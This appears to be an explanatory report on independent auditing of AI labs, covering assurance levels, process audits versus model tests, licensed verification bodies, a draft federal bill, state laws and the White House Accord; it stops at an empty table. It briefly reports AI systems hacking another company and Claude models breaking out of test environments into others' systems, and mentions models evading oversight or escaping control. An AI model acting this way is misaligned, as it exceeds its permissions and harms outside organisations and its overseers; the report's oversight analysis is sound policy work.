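# Independent Ethics Inspection of AI Labs: What Auditors Can Verify and Where Audits Fall Short

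## What is an independent inspection of an AI lab?

In an independent inspection of an AI lab, outsiders check whether a company that trains advanced AI models is following a rule or keeping a promise. They examine the company's systems and records, question its staff, and report to people who cannot inspect the company themselves. Auditors have checked company accounts in this way for more than a century, but the practice is new to AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had no better access than an ordinary customer. They mostly tested models and did little work on how the companies manage risk.

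### What happens inside a lab

The best-known AI labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab starts by gathering vast amounts of text, code and images, much of it from the public web, and pays people to add what the web lacks. These workers, whom labs often hire through contracting firms, label material as harmful or harmless, write sample answers, and mark which of two model answers is better. An ethics inspection might well cover how a lab treats these workers and the people whose writing it collected, although much of the data work happens outside the lab's offices.

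The model is then trained. Computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further rounds of training use the contractors' judgements to shape how it answers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the company puts around its public product, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at how a lab stores the weights.

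Before release, the lab tests the model. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes two steps. Staff first measure whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other staff may already be using the model by then, because labs use new models for their own research and programming before releasing them, and some models are never released. Release means offering the model through an app or through an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. The lab also adds standing instructions, filters and tools around the model, and can change any of them at any time.

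Brundage and colleagues point out that, besides its public product, a lab keeps intermediate versions of its models, research models, previews for partners, versions for single customers, and in-house tools with wider permissions than the public product. They therefore want auditors to cover a lab's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of hardware use could reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that nobody announced. Knowing who decides what, and under which incentives, helps an auditor judge how far to trust the lab's documents.

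### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies classify checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, a first-party check is one that a supplier carries out on itself. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a buyer. A third-party check comes from a person or organisation that is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. A lab's safety team carries out a first-party check when it tries to make the lab's own model misbehave. A bank that tests the model before buying access carries out a second-party check, and a research institute that tests it with no stake in the matter carries out a third-party one.

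An assessor from outside the company is not necessarily independent. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts for the company and under its control performs a first-party check, and some of what labs describe as external assessment fits this description. The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming the lab's own tests, probing its safety claims with different methods, and supplying expertise or labour that the lab lacks. An expert brought in for the third purpose, on tasks that the lab directs, is closer to a temporary employee than to an inspector.

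ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An auditor paid by the lab can therefore count as a third party and still have a reason to please the lab.

Standards differ on how to classify regulators. The ISO/IEC vocabulary gives regulators that protect consumers as an example of a second party, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) counts government agencies and regulatory authorities as third parties. For an AI lab, the simpler test is whether the checker belongs to the company or buys from it, and a regulator does neither.

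According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*, a boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery in January 1865, and boiler operators in Baden then founded an association for regular, voluntary inspection, based on an English model. Its success led the state to give up its own inspections. Similar associations spread through Germany and began inspecting lifts and motor vehicles too. In 1936 they became the *Technische Überwachungsvereine* (technical monitoring associations), or TÜV, according to TÜV Rheinland, one of their successors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) take the TÜV as their model and urge the AI industry to create such bodies before its first disaster.

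### Evaluation, inspection, audit and certification

Suppose a lab has promised in its safety framework, its published rules for handling severe risks, that before releasing any new model it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons.

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. For example, scoring a model's answers to questions about pathogens is an evaluation, even if there is no pass mark. They use "verification" to mean confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a lab's claim that it ran the tests on a certain date.

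In an inspection, the inspector goes into the lab to read the test logs, look at the machines that ran the tests and question the people who ran them. ISO/IEC use the word more broadly, for examining any object and determining whether it meets requirements, and they allow the inspector to rely on professional judgement where the requirements are general.

An audit covers everything from the company's promise to the reported conclusion. ISO defines it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the company fulfils the criteria. After the audit, a third party may certify the company by issuing a statement that it has met the requirements. ISO/IEC add that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. In accreditation, an authoritative body confirms that a certifier or testing house is competent and impartial.

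Accountants use "audit" more narrowly, to mean an examination of financial statements, and call the broader category of checks "assurance". In *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, Paul Winrow of the accountancy firm Mazars warned that calling a check of sustainability data an audit could lead readers to expect too much of it. Readers could make the same mistake with AI, where writers use "audit" for anything from a few weeks of testing to years of oversight.

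### The parts of an audit

Accountants have also set out what a check needs before anyone should rely on it. The *2021 Handbook Volume 3* (2021) from the IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, lists five elements: a three-party relationship between the practitioner, the party responsible for the matter and the intended users; an appropriate subject; suitable criteria; sufficient evidence; and a written report.

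The subject of an audit need not be financial. The IAASB framework also covers systems, processes and behaviour, and its examples include corporate governance and human resource practices. But auditors must be able to identify the subject and assess it consistently, as ICAEW's *The five elements* explains. "Whether the lab ran its biological-weapons test on each model before releasing it" meets that requirement, but "the lab's ethics" does not.

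The criterion is the standard an auditor judges the lab against. ISO accepts policies, procedures, legal requirements, contractual obligations and industry standards, so an auditor could use a statute, where one applies, or the lab's own safety framework. The choice matters because a lab that has promised little can easily keep its promises. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and many ethical principles are too vague to qualify. Under the IAASB framework, an auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable for the whole subject can audit just the part they fit, but the report may then have to make clear that it does not cover all of the original subject. For example, a lab that asked for an audit of its "responsible development" might receive a sound report that covers only its incident log.

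Evidence consists of records, statements and other information that the auditor can verify. At a lab, it might include test logs, minutes of the meeting that approved a release, records of computer use and interviews with engineers. ISO expects auditors to work from samples, since they have limited time and money.

An auditor can reach a conclusion in two ways. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the company measures itself and makes a statement, and the auditor concludes whether that statement is free of serious error. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring too. If a lab published a finding that its model gives no dangerous help with pathogens, an auditor in an attestation engagement would examine how the lab reached it, while one in a direct engagement would design and run their own test. Under "agreed-upon procedures", the practitioner carries out steps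 that the client has approved and lists the findings without giving a conclusion, and the IAASB does not count the result as assurance.

The report must be intended for someone other than the inspected party. That reader may belong to the same company, as when a supervisory board wants to know whether the executives' account is accurate, but the people responsible for what is being inspected cannot be the only users. The IAASB also requires that the criteria be available to the intended users. A public announcement that a lab has passed an audit against an unpublished standard would fail that requirement, since readers could not tell what the lab had passed.

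### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two auditors can inspect the same lab and find nothing wrong, yet their inspections can justify quite different degrees of confidence. Accountants recognise two levels of assurance. IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and limited assurance as substantially lower though still meaningful. An audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance.

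Readers can tell from the wording of the conclusion which level of assurance the auditor reached. In the sample wording from ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, reasonable assurance, the higher level, ends in a positive statement: "in our opinion, the management assertion on XYZ is reasonably stated." For limited assurance, the auditor writes only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to matter to the reader. An auditor who checked very little could truthfully write the same thing, so the value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the auditor checked. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance.

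The difference in work is mostly fewer or different tests and smaller samples. Suppose a lab made several thousand changes to its released systems in a year and skipped the required safety review for one in twenty of them. An auditor who picks ten changes at random has about a 60% chance of finding no violation (0.95^10). With sixty changes, the chance falls to about 5%. If neither auditor found a violation, both could truthfully report that nothing came to their attention. The calculation assumes that the lab's list of changes is complete, which an auditor would have to establish separately.

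Limited assurance works fairly well for a listed company's half-year accounts, which auditors check mainly by questioning managers and comparing figures with earlier ones. According to ICAEW, this is because the auditor already knows the client from the annual audit and double-entry bookkeeping tends to expose errors. Non-financial information often has neither advantage, as in ICAEW's example of a carbon footprint that one employee calculated on a spreadsheet. A lab's record of its safety tests is probably more like that spreadsheet than like a company's accounts.

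For AI labs, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels instead of two. The lowest involves weeks or a few months with one system and a limited amount of confidential material. The second takes months at least and adds internal documents and interviews across the company. The third is a multi-year engagement with white-box access, which lets auditors examine a model's internals as well as send it questions. The fourth is continuous verification that could detect active deception. In January 2026 they judged that the upper two were not yet feasible, and that audits at the lower two may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Relying on a clean report from the lower two levels therefore partly means assuming that the lab did not try to deceive its auditors.

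At any level, the conclusion covers only what the auditor examined. In the ICAEW article, Gill Spaul of the accountancy network Crowe Global said that a favourable opinion on a sustainability report means the company has reported appropriately, not that it is green. An auditor can even approve a report in which the company says it is failing to collect the data it needs. By the same logic, a lab that truthfully disclosed skipping its safety tests could receive a clean opinion on the disclosure.

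### Checking the process and testing the system

A driver worried about the brakes on a new car could go to the brake factory and read its inspection records, which would show whether workers measured each batch, who signed it off, and what happened to the parts that failed. Or the driver could take the car onto an empty road and brake hard. The records cover thousands of cars, including some that haven't left the factory yet, but they are of little use if the factory measures the wrong thing. The road test shows directly whether this car stops, but only on that surface and on that day.

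Outsiders can check an AI lab in two ways. In a process audit, they check whether the lab has certain procedures and follows them. For example, they check whether the lab tested the model before release, whether the people who could have stopped the release saw the results, and whether anyone overruled them. In a system test, they examine the model itself. They might ask it for help with a weapon or try to get past its safeguards, and they record what it does.

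A lab can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model if those procedures prescribe a poor test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A system test can be accurate for the model tested but misleading about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The public product may be well controlled while an internal version with wider permissions is not, or the lab may loosen a filter the week after the test. The comparison with brakes fails here because a lab makes its versions differ on purpose, whereas cars of one model are meant to be alike, so a road test of one is evidence about the others.

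Some checks combine testing the model with reviewing the lab's process. For example, an assessor can re-run a lab's own test with the same prompts and scoring to check whether the lab ran it properly and reported the result correctly. The Frontier Model Forum says this helps expose mistakes in the original testing and scores that shift when a prompt is worded slightly differently. The assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, which the Forum acknowledges is often difficult to arrange.

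## What has been proposed, and what do laws and agreements now require?

Labs usually show confidential material to outside assessors under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues found that labs can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Most proposals for inspecting AI labs would take some of those decisions away from the lab. The proposals differ over who inspects, what the inspectors may see, who pays them, who reads the report and what happens after a bad finding, and few settle all five.

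Governments have taken only limited steps so far. In 2026 Illinois made annual independent audits compulsory for developers of the most advanced models. California and Virginia passed laws about the auditors, and two members of Congress published a draft bill that would license auditors nationwide. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but they face no penalty if they don't.

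### Reviews against the lab's own rules

The most modest proposal is a compliance review, in which an outside reviewer checks whether the lab follows its own safety framework. In the simplest version, the lab chooses and pays the reviewer and publishes a summary.

Staff who expect such a review are more likely to follow the rules, and the board of directors learns whether managers have described the company accurately. But every reviewer is another person who could leak details of the lab's security, the work takes money and engineers' time, and a poor result can embarrass a lab that volunteered while a rival that refused escapes notice. Labs can reduce the risk of leaks by borrowing practices from industries where outsiders routinely handle secrets.

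If the reviewer reports after the model is on sale, a finding that the lab skipped a test can change how the lab handles its next model but comes too late for this one. A review before release could hold the model back, provided the lab has agreed in advance to wait for the result. Without such an agreement, the lab's managers, who may have broken the rule themselves, decide what to do about a bad finding.

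The lab also writes the standard it is reviewed against, so if it expects to miss that standard, it can pass by lowering it before the review.

### Audits of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues try to close that gap by proposing that auditors check a lab's claims and also judge its systems and practices against the lab's own policies, the regulations that apply to it and industry best practice.

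They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the AI, from buggy code to the pursuit of a wrong goal; theft of models or users' data; and social harms from use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The last category is much broader than what American lawmakers regulate in frontier models, where they are usually concerned with mass casualties.

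Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits. They recommend the lowest for every "frontier" developer, meaning one whose systems are at most a year behind the best. This level matches the best work outside assessors were already doing at the start of 2026. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the companies closest to the state of the art move soon to the second level, where auditors take less on trust.

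Auditors would have access to whatever their level of assurance required, which might include a model's internals, the training process, the division of computing power between projects, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the lab under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarise documents that no auditor may read. AI summaries could prevent many disputes over trade secrets, but the auditors would need a way to check them, especially if the lab supplied the AI.

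A recent case suggests why auditors need access to records and staff. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report on events at OpenAI before one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The newspaper, which had seen company emails, reported that staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before the hack and that the company had ignored them. It also reported that executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. An auditor who could read the emails and talk to staff might have learned this in time to act, but could not have learned it by questioning the finished model.

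These audits' findings would also expire. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because labs keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of those conditions fails. If an auditor approved a model on the assumption that a certain filter was running, removing the filter would cancel the approval. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture in depth, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest.

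The full report would go to the lab's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The lab could correct factual errors before publication but could not negotiate the conclusions. The paper calls for an urgent search for alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the audited company pays the auditor. In the meantime, it asks for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop labs from choosing auditors for their leniency, and a waiting period for people who move between labs and audit firms.

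The proposal relies largely on those who do business with a lab to put pressure on it if it does badly in an audit. Governments could demand an audit before they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence, and could require their suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Investors and insurers would act on the audit results. A lab that could do without such customers and insurers would face much less pressure.

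Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These contributors know the field well, but their organisations would probably benefit from more auditing.

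### Licensed verification organisations

Another approach is for government to license private inspectors to check the labs. Supporters call these inspectors independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The government needs enough expertise to judge the inspectors, but doesn't need the staff to inspect every lab itself.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft for the US House of Representatives dated 2 June 2026, sets out a version of IVO licensing in legal detail. The director of a Center for AI Standards and Innovation within the Commerce Department would oversee the licensing.

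The draft covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with more than $500 million is a large frontier developer and has more duties. A small company could therefore train a very powerful model and stay outside the law until its revenue grew.

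Within a year of the law's enactment, a large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things:

- how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests its models against them;
- how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
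- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- how it manages the risks of using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets round an oversight mechanism.

The company would have to review the framework every year. If it made a significant change, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. This wouldn't stop the company from lowering its standards just before an audit, but outsiders could see that it had.

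A developer of either size would also have to publish a report on each new model by the day of release, with the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which it used third parties. It could not knowingly make false statements in that report about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. It could black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but would have to describe and justify each cut. It would also have to keep the blacked-out text for five years, which would let someone with legal authority check later whether the cuts were honest.

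The draft defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of three ways. The model might give help, not publicly available, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. An IVO could complete its statutory work without examining how the lab treats its data workers, whether its product harms lonely users, or what an army might lawfully do with the model.

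#### What an IVO would have to decide

An IVO's audit would check whether the developer had complied with the law, which is close to an ordinary compliance audit. It would also judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. That judgement is much harder because, under the draft, safeguards are acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

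Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. If its anticipated benefits are worth $10 billion, its safeguards are acceptable on the most natural reading of the definition. A second model with the same risk but anticipated benefits of $500 million would fail. A developer may therefore leave more risk in place when the anticipated benefits are larger. The definition also leaves open who must receive the benefits, so an IVO might have to decide whether the developer's profits count. Two competent and honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions about one lab, since the probability of a disaster that has never happened is largely a matter of judgement.

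To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests and audit methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe corrective action and verify that the lab had taken it. If an IVO found a problem, it would therefore first tell the lab how to correct it. Before granting the licence, the director would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it audits have acceptable safeguards against each type of catastrophic risk.

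This requirement is hard to meet. Audits cannot yet rule out serious deception, so a lab that successfully hid a dangerous capability would defeat any plan. If the director applied the requirement strictly, there might be nobody to license, while a loose reading would allow an IVO to hold a government licence that overstates what its methods can deliver.

The rules on losing a licence are more promising. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it departed seriously from its plan, if it lost its independence, if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. An IVO that passed labs too easily would therefore risk its business. How strongly this deters leniency depends on how soon anyone notices a mistake. If a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, a careless IVO could operate for a long time before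 one exposed it.

The draft requires IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to check their own leaders and staff for conflicts of interest. It leaves the details to regulations, which would have to specify whether an organisation that depends on fees from AI labs can count as independent of the AI industry.

#### Reports and penalties

IVOs would submit their reports to the government through a secure channel, and the new centre would analyse them. From January 2028, the centre's director would make annual recommendations to Congress and identify gaps in the centre's legal powers. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

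Breaking the transparency rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million. That is nearly three-quarters of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but less than three days' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The federal Attorney General could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had opted to receive the incident reports.

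The transparency section would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, so the duty to have one might bind them for only two years. The draft also contains a section on the "federalization" of state laws about AI model development, which suggests that federal rules would replace at least some of those laws.

### Inspection by rival governments

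Some researchers want an international agreement to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability until someone can build it safely. A government that signed would want to know that the others were complying, since a country that carried on in secret could gain a decisive lead. Unlike a lab's auditors, its inspectors would be looking for training runs that another country had hidden. The lab's own list of models and tests would be of little help, so they would have to examine the computing hardware.

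They would also need the highest of the four assurance levels, because the possibility of deception is the whole reason for such an inspection. That level was not yet achievable at the start of 2026. The labs would have stronger grounds for secrecy than with a private auditor, since the inspectors would answer to a foreign government that has its own AI companies to favour. Governments would have to handle a bad finding through diplomacy, and it might end the agreement.

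### What American states have enacted

With no federal statute, states have started to build parts of an audit system. The table compares their laws with the federal draft and companies' promises to the White House.

| Measure | Form | Who has to act | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State law, 2025 | AI developers | Design risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them; government bodies can verify the claims |
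| Illinois SB 315 | State law, 2026 | AI developers | Have an independent third-party audit every year |
| California SB 813 | State law, 2026 | A state agency | Convene working groups to set standards and procedures for IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | State law, 2026 | AI auditors | Register with the state before offering or conducting an audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | State law, 2026 | A legislative commission | Study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation |
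| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | AI developers and IVOs | Publish frameworks; audits by licensed IVOs |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement, September 2026 | Six companies | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains its rationale. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. It lets companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims.

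California's law has already inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to Ziosi, California still has to make basic choices, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters a great deal to auditors, who can check a framework line by line if it names the test, the passing score and the person who signs off, but can check almost nothing in one that says the company "takes biological risk seriously."

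Illinois went further by requiring frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, also sets requirements for access and for retaining and publishing audit results. Developers must also publish a framework on catastrophic risk, update it annually, and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified model. The framework has to cover cybersecurity and internal governance, so an auditor in Illinois has reason to examine the company as well as its models.

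A yearly audit suits a company's chain of command, which may well stay the same all year, better than it suits the safeguards on its models. The models will probably change in that time, so an auditor's assessment of one version's safeguards could be out of date before the report appears. The company must also report before each deployment, which partly makes up for this, but it writes those reports itself.

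California's two laws of 2026 regulate auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency convenes working groups to set standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. The registry may also affect audits under the Illinois law, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. An auditor doing the yearly check for Illinois would probably do much of the work in California and might need to register there.

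A ban on unregistered auditors should keep out some incompetent firms. But if the state defines an AI audit broadly enough to include academics who test a public chatbot and publish what they find, the ban would also restrict outside scrutiny that doesn't need the lab's permission.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend a law for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) under a new or existing state agency. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to take up a bill in early 2027 if the work goes to plan.

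The coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures, compares AI auditors with the large accounting firms. It argues that those firms stake their reputations on every set of accounts they sign, and that a single fraud can destroy one, as Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But the example can also suggest that an auditor may approve fraudulent accounts despite the risk to its reputation, since Arthur Andersen had as much reputation to lose as any auditor in the world.

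State lawmakers also have little to build on. The coalition says the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023, which is voluntary and now under revision. It is meant to help organisations build trustworthiness into how they design, develop and use AI. A state that wants to use it as an audit standard still has to define what counts as a failure.

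### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document including the page of signatures. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it sets out:

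1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they stay aligned with their developers' aims, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
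4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved, including the external auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The language about hacking followed recent reports from Anthropic of four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents of their own.

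The auditor in this scheme reports to the company's directors, who decide what to do. This works reasonably well for a board that wants to know whether its managers are telling it the truth. It does much less for outsiders, who have to rely on the board to act and who learn about the findings only if someone publishes them.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements, and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The agreement depends on external auditors, but Trump told reporters that the models' complexity made it very hard for outsiders to get into them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the commitments as a start.

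#### The deadline for hiring an auditor

The Accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, by 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce the internal controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

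The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards are ready. An auditor hired in December can spend January getting to know the company, but it can't say whether the controls meet the standards until those exist. At its January meeting, the board may then have to review compliance without a finished audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

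The White House's wording also leaves the auditor's task unclear. In the Accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, which is mostly a check on the company. Under the December statement, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If the auditor is meant to monitor model safety as well as the team, the job may involve continuous testing of the models, which takes different skills and access.

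#### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may provide it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord fails to say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to judge whether they work. Another might agree on an audit too narrow to cover the largest risks, and customers could then take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

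Desai has a stake in the matter, but her objection is sound because the Accord's short text leaves these choices to the companies. She proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, and independent review of the auditors' quality. She adds that an assessor must be free to report a serious vulnerability even when the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope.

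She also thinks that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms can do the job alone. Evaluators understand models and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. In one attempt to combine these skills, the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and the AI Underwriting Company already offer a standard examination of a company's controls together with a certificate for AI agents, which involves new technical tests every quarter. Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers, and wants the requirements to vary with the risk.

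The signatories may fill many of the gaps themselves, since they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They know the technology best, and common standards would make audits of different labs easier to compare. But the companies would then be writing the criteria for their own audits, and the weakest standard that all six can accept could become the norm.

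Some critics doubt that promises of this kind can do much. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Liability works without an inspector because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. But courts usually act after the harm, and a payout is of limited use when a disaster kills thousands of people or costs more than the company is worth.

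The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law. When the companies signed it, Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the proposals in an earlier report by the House AI task force were obsolete because the technology had advanced, and that consensus on new ones was "elusive".

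## Which ethical standards are definite enough to audit against?

Suppose two auditors agree on every fact about how a lab trained its model, including that it copied a million books without asking the authors. One thinks this was theft, while the other thinks a machine may learn from a book just as a person may. They will disagree about whether the lab is ethical, and more inspection won't settle the disagreement because it is about right and wrong.

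Two auditors would agree on a narrower question, such as whether the lab kept a promise to buy a licence for every book it used. Both would compare the list of books with the list of licences and find the same licences missing. So someone has to give auditors a criterion before they begin. Otherwise they will judge the lab by their own morals, and their findings will depend more on those morals than on what the lab did.

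A criterion is definite to the extent that competent auditors who see the same evidence will reach the same conclusion. The definite criteria aren't always the important ones. For example, auditors can check whether a lab pays the minimum wage much more easily than whether it should be building the model at all.

### Ranking the criteria

Legal duties are usually the most definite, because a statute normally states who owes what to whom and courts have often settled the doubtful cases. Some are less definite, such as the weighing of benefits against catastrophic risk in the draft federal bill. Laws also tend to set a minimum, so a lab can obey all of them and still treat people badly.

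A company's published promises can go further than the law and be just as exact, but the company chooses the wording. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has forbidden users to be cruel to its Claude models. Goa (2026) explains in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the ban covers only behaviour that is "sustained and needless", and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and the testing of models. Two auditors reading the same hour of insults could easily disagree about whether it was needless. They would agree about whether Claude had followed a rule to end the conversation after a third warning.

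Management standards are less definite about conduct. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. To be certified, a company must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An auditor can confirm that the company has done all of this. But the company sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept, and it may leave out a control on the standard's list if it gives a reason. Two labs with very different ideas of acceptable risk could therefore both be certified.

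Contested values such as fairness and human dignity are the least definite standards to audit against. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) cites a list of more than 20 mathematical measures of fairness, and some of these conflict. For example, one measure requires a hiring tool to select the same share of each group, while another requires it to treat similar applicants alike. If applicants from one group have more experience on average, a tool that favors experienced applicants can't satisfy both. An auditor who reports only that the tool is fair has chosen a measure without telling the reader which one.

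The order is only a rule of thumb, since a precise promise is easier to audit than a vague law. Still, it suggests that auditors can handle an important value by finding a law or promise that captures part of it, auditing that part, and admitting that the rest remains open.

### What could an auditor sign?

The table applies this to five subjects an ethics inspection of a lab might cover. The middle column assumes that the law or the lab has already set the criterion and that the evidence is favourable.

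| Subject | An auditor could sign | An auditor could not sign |
|---|---|---|
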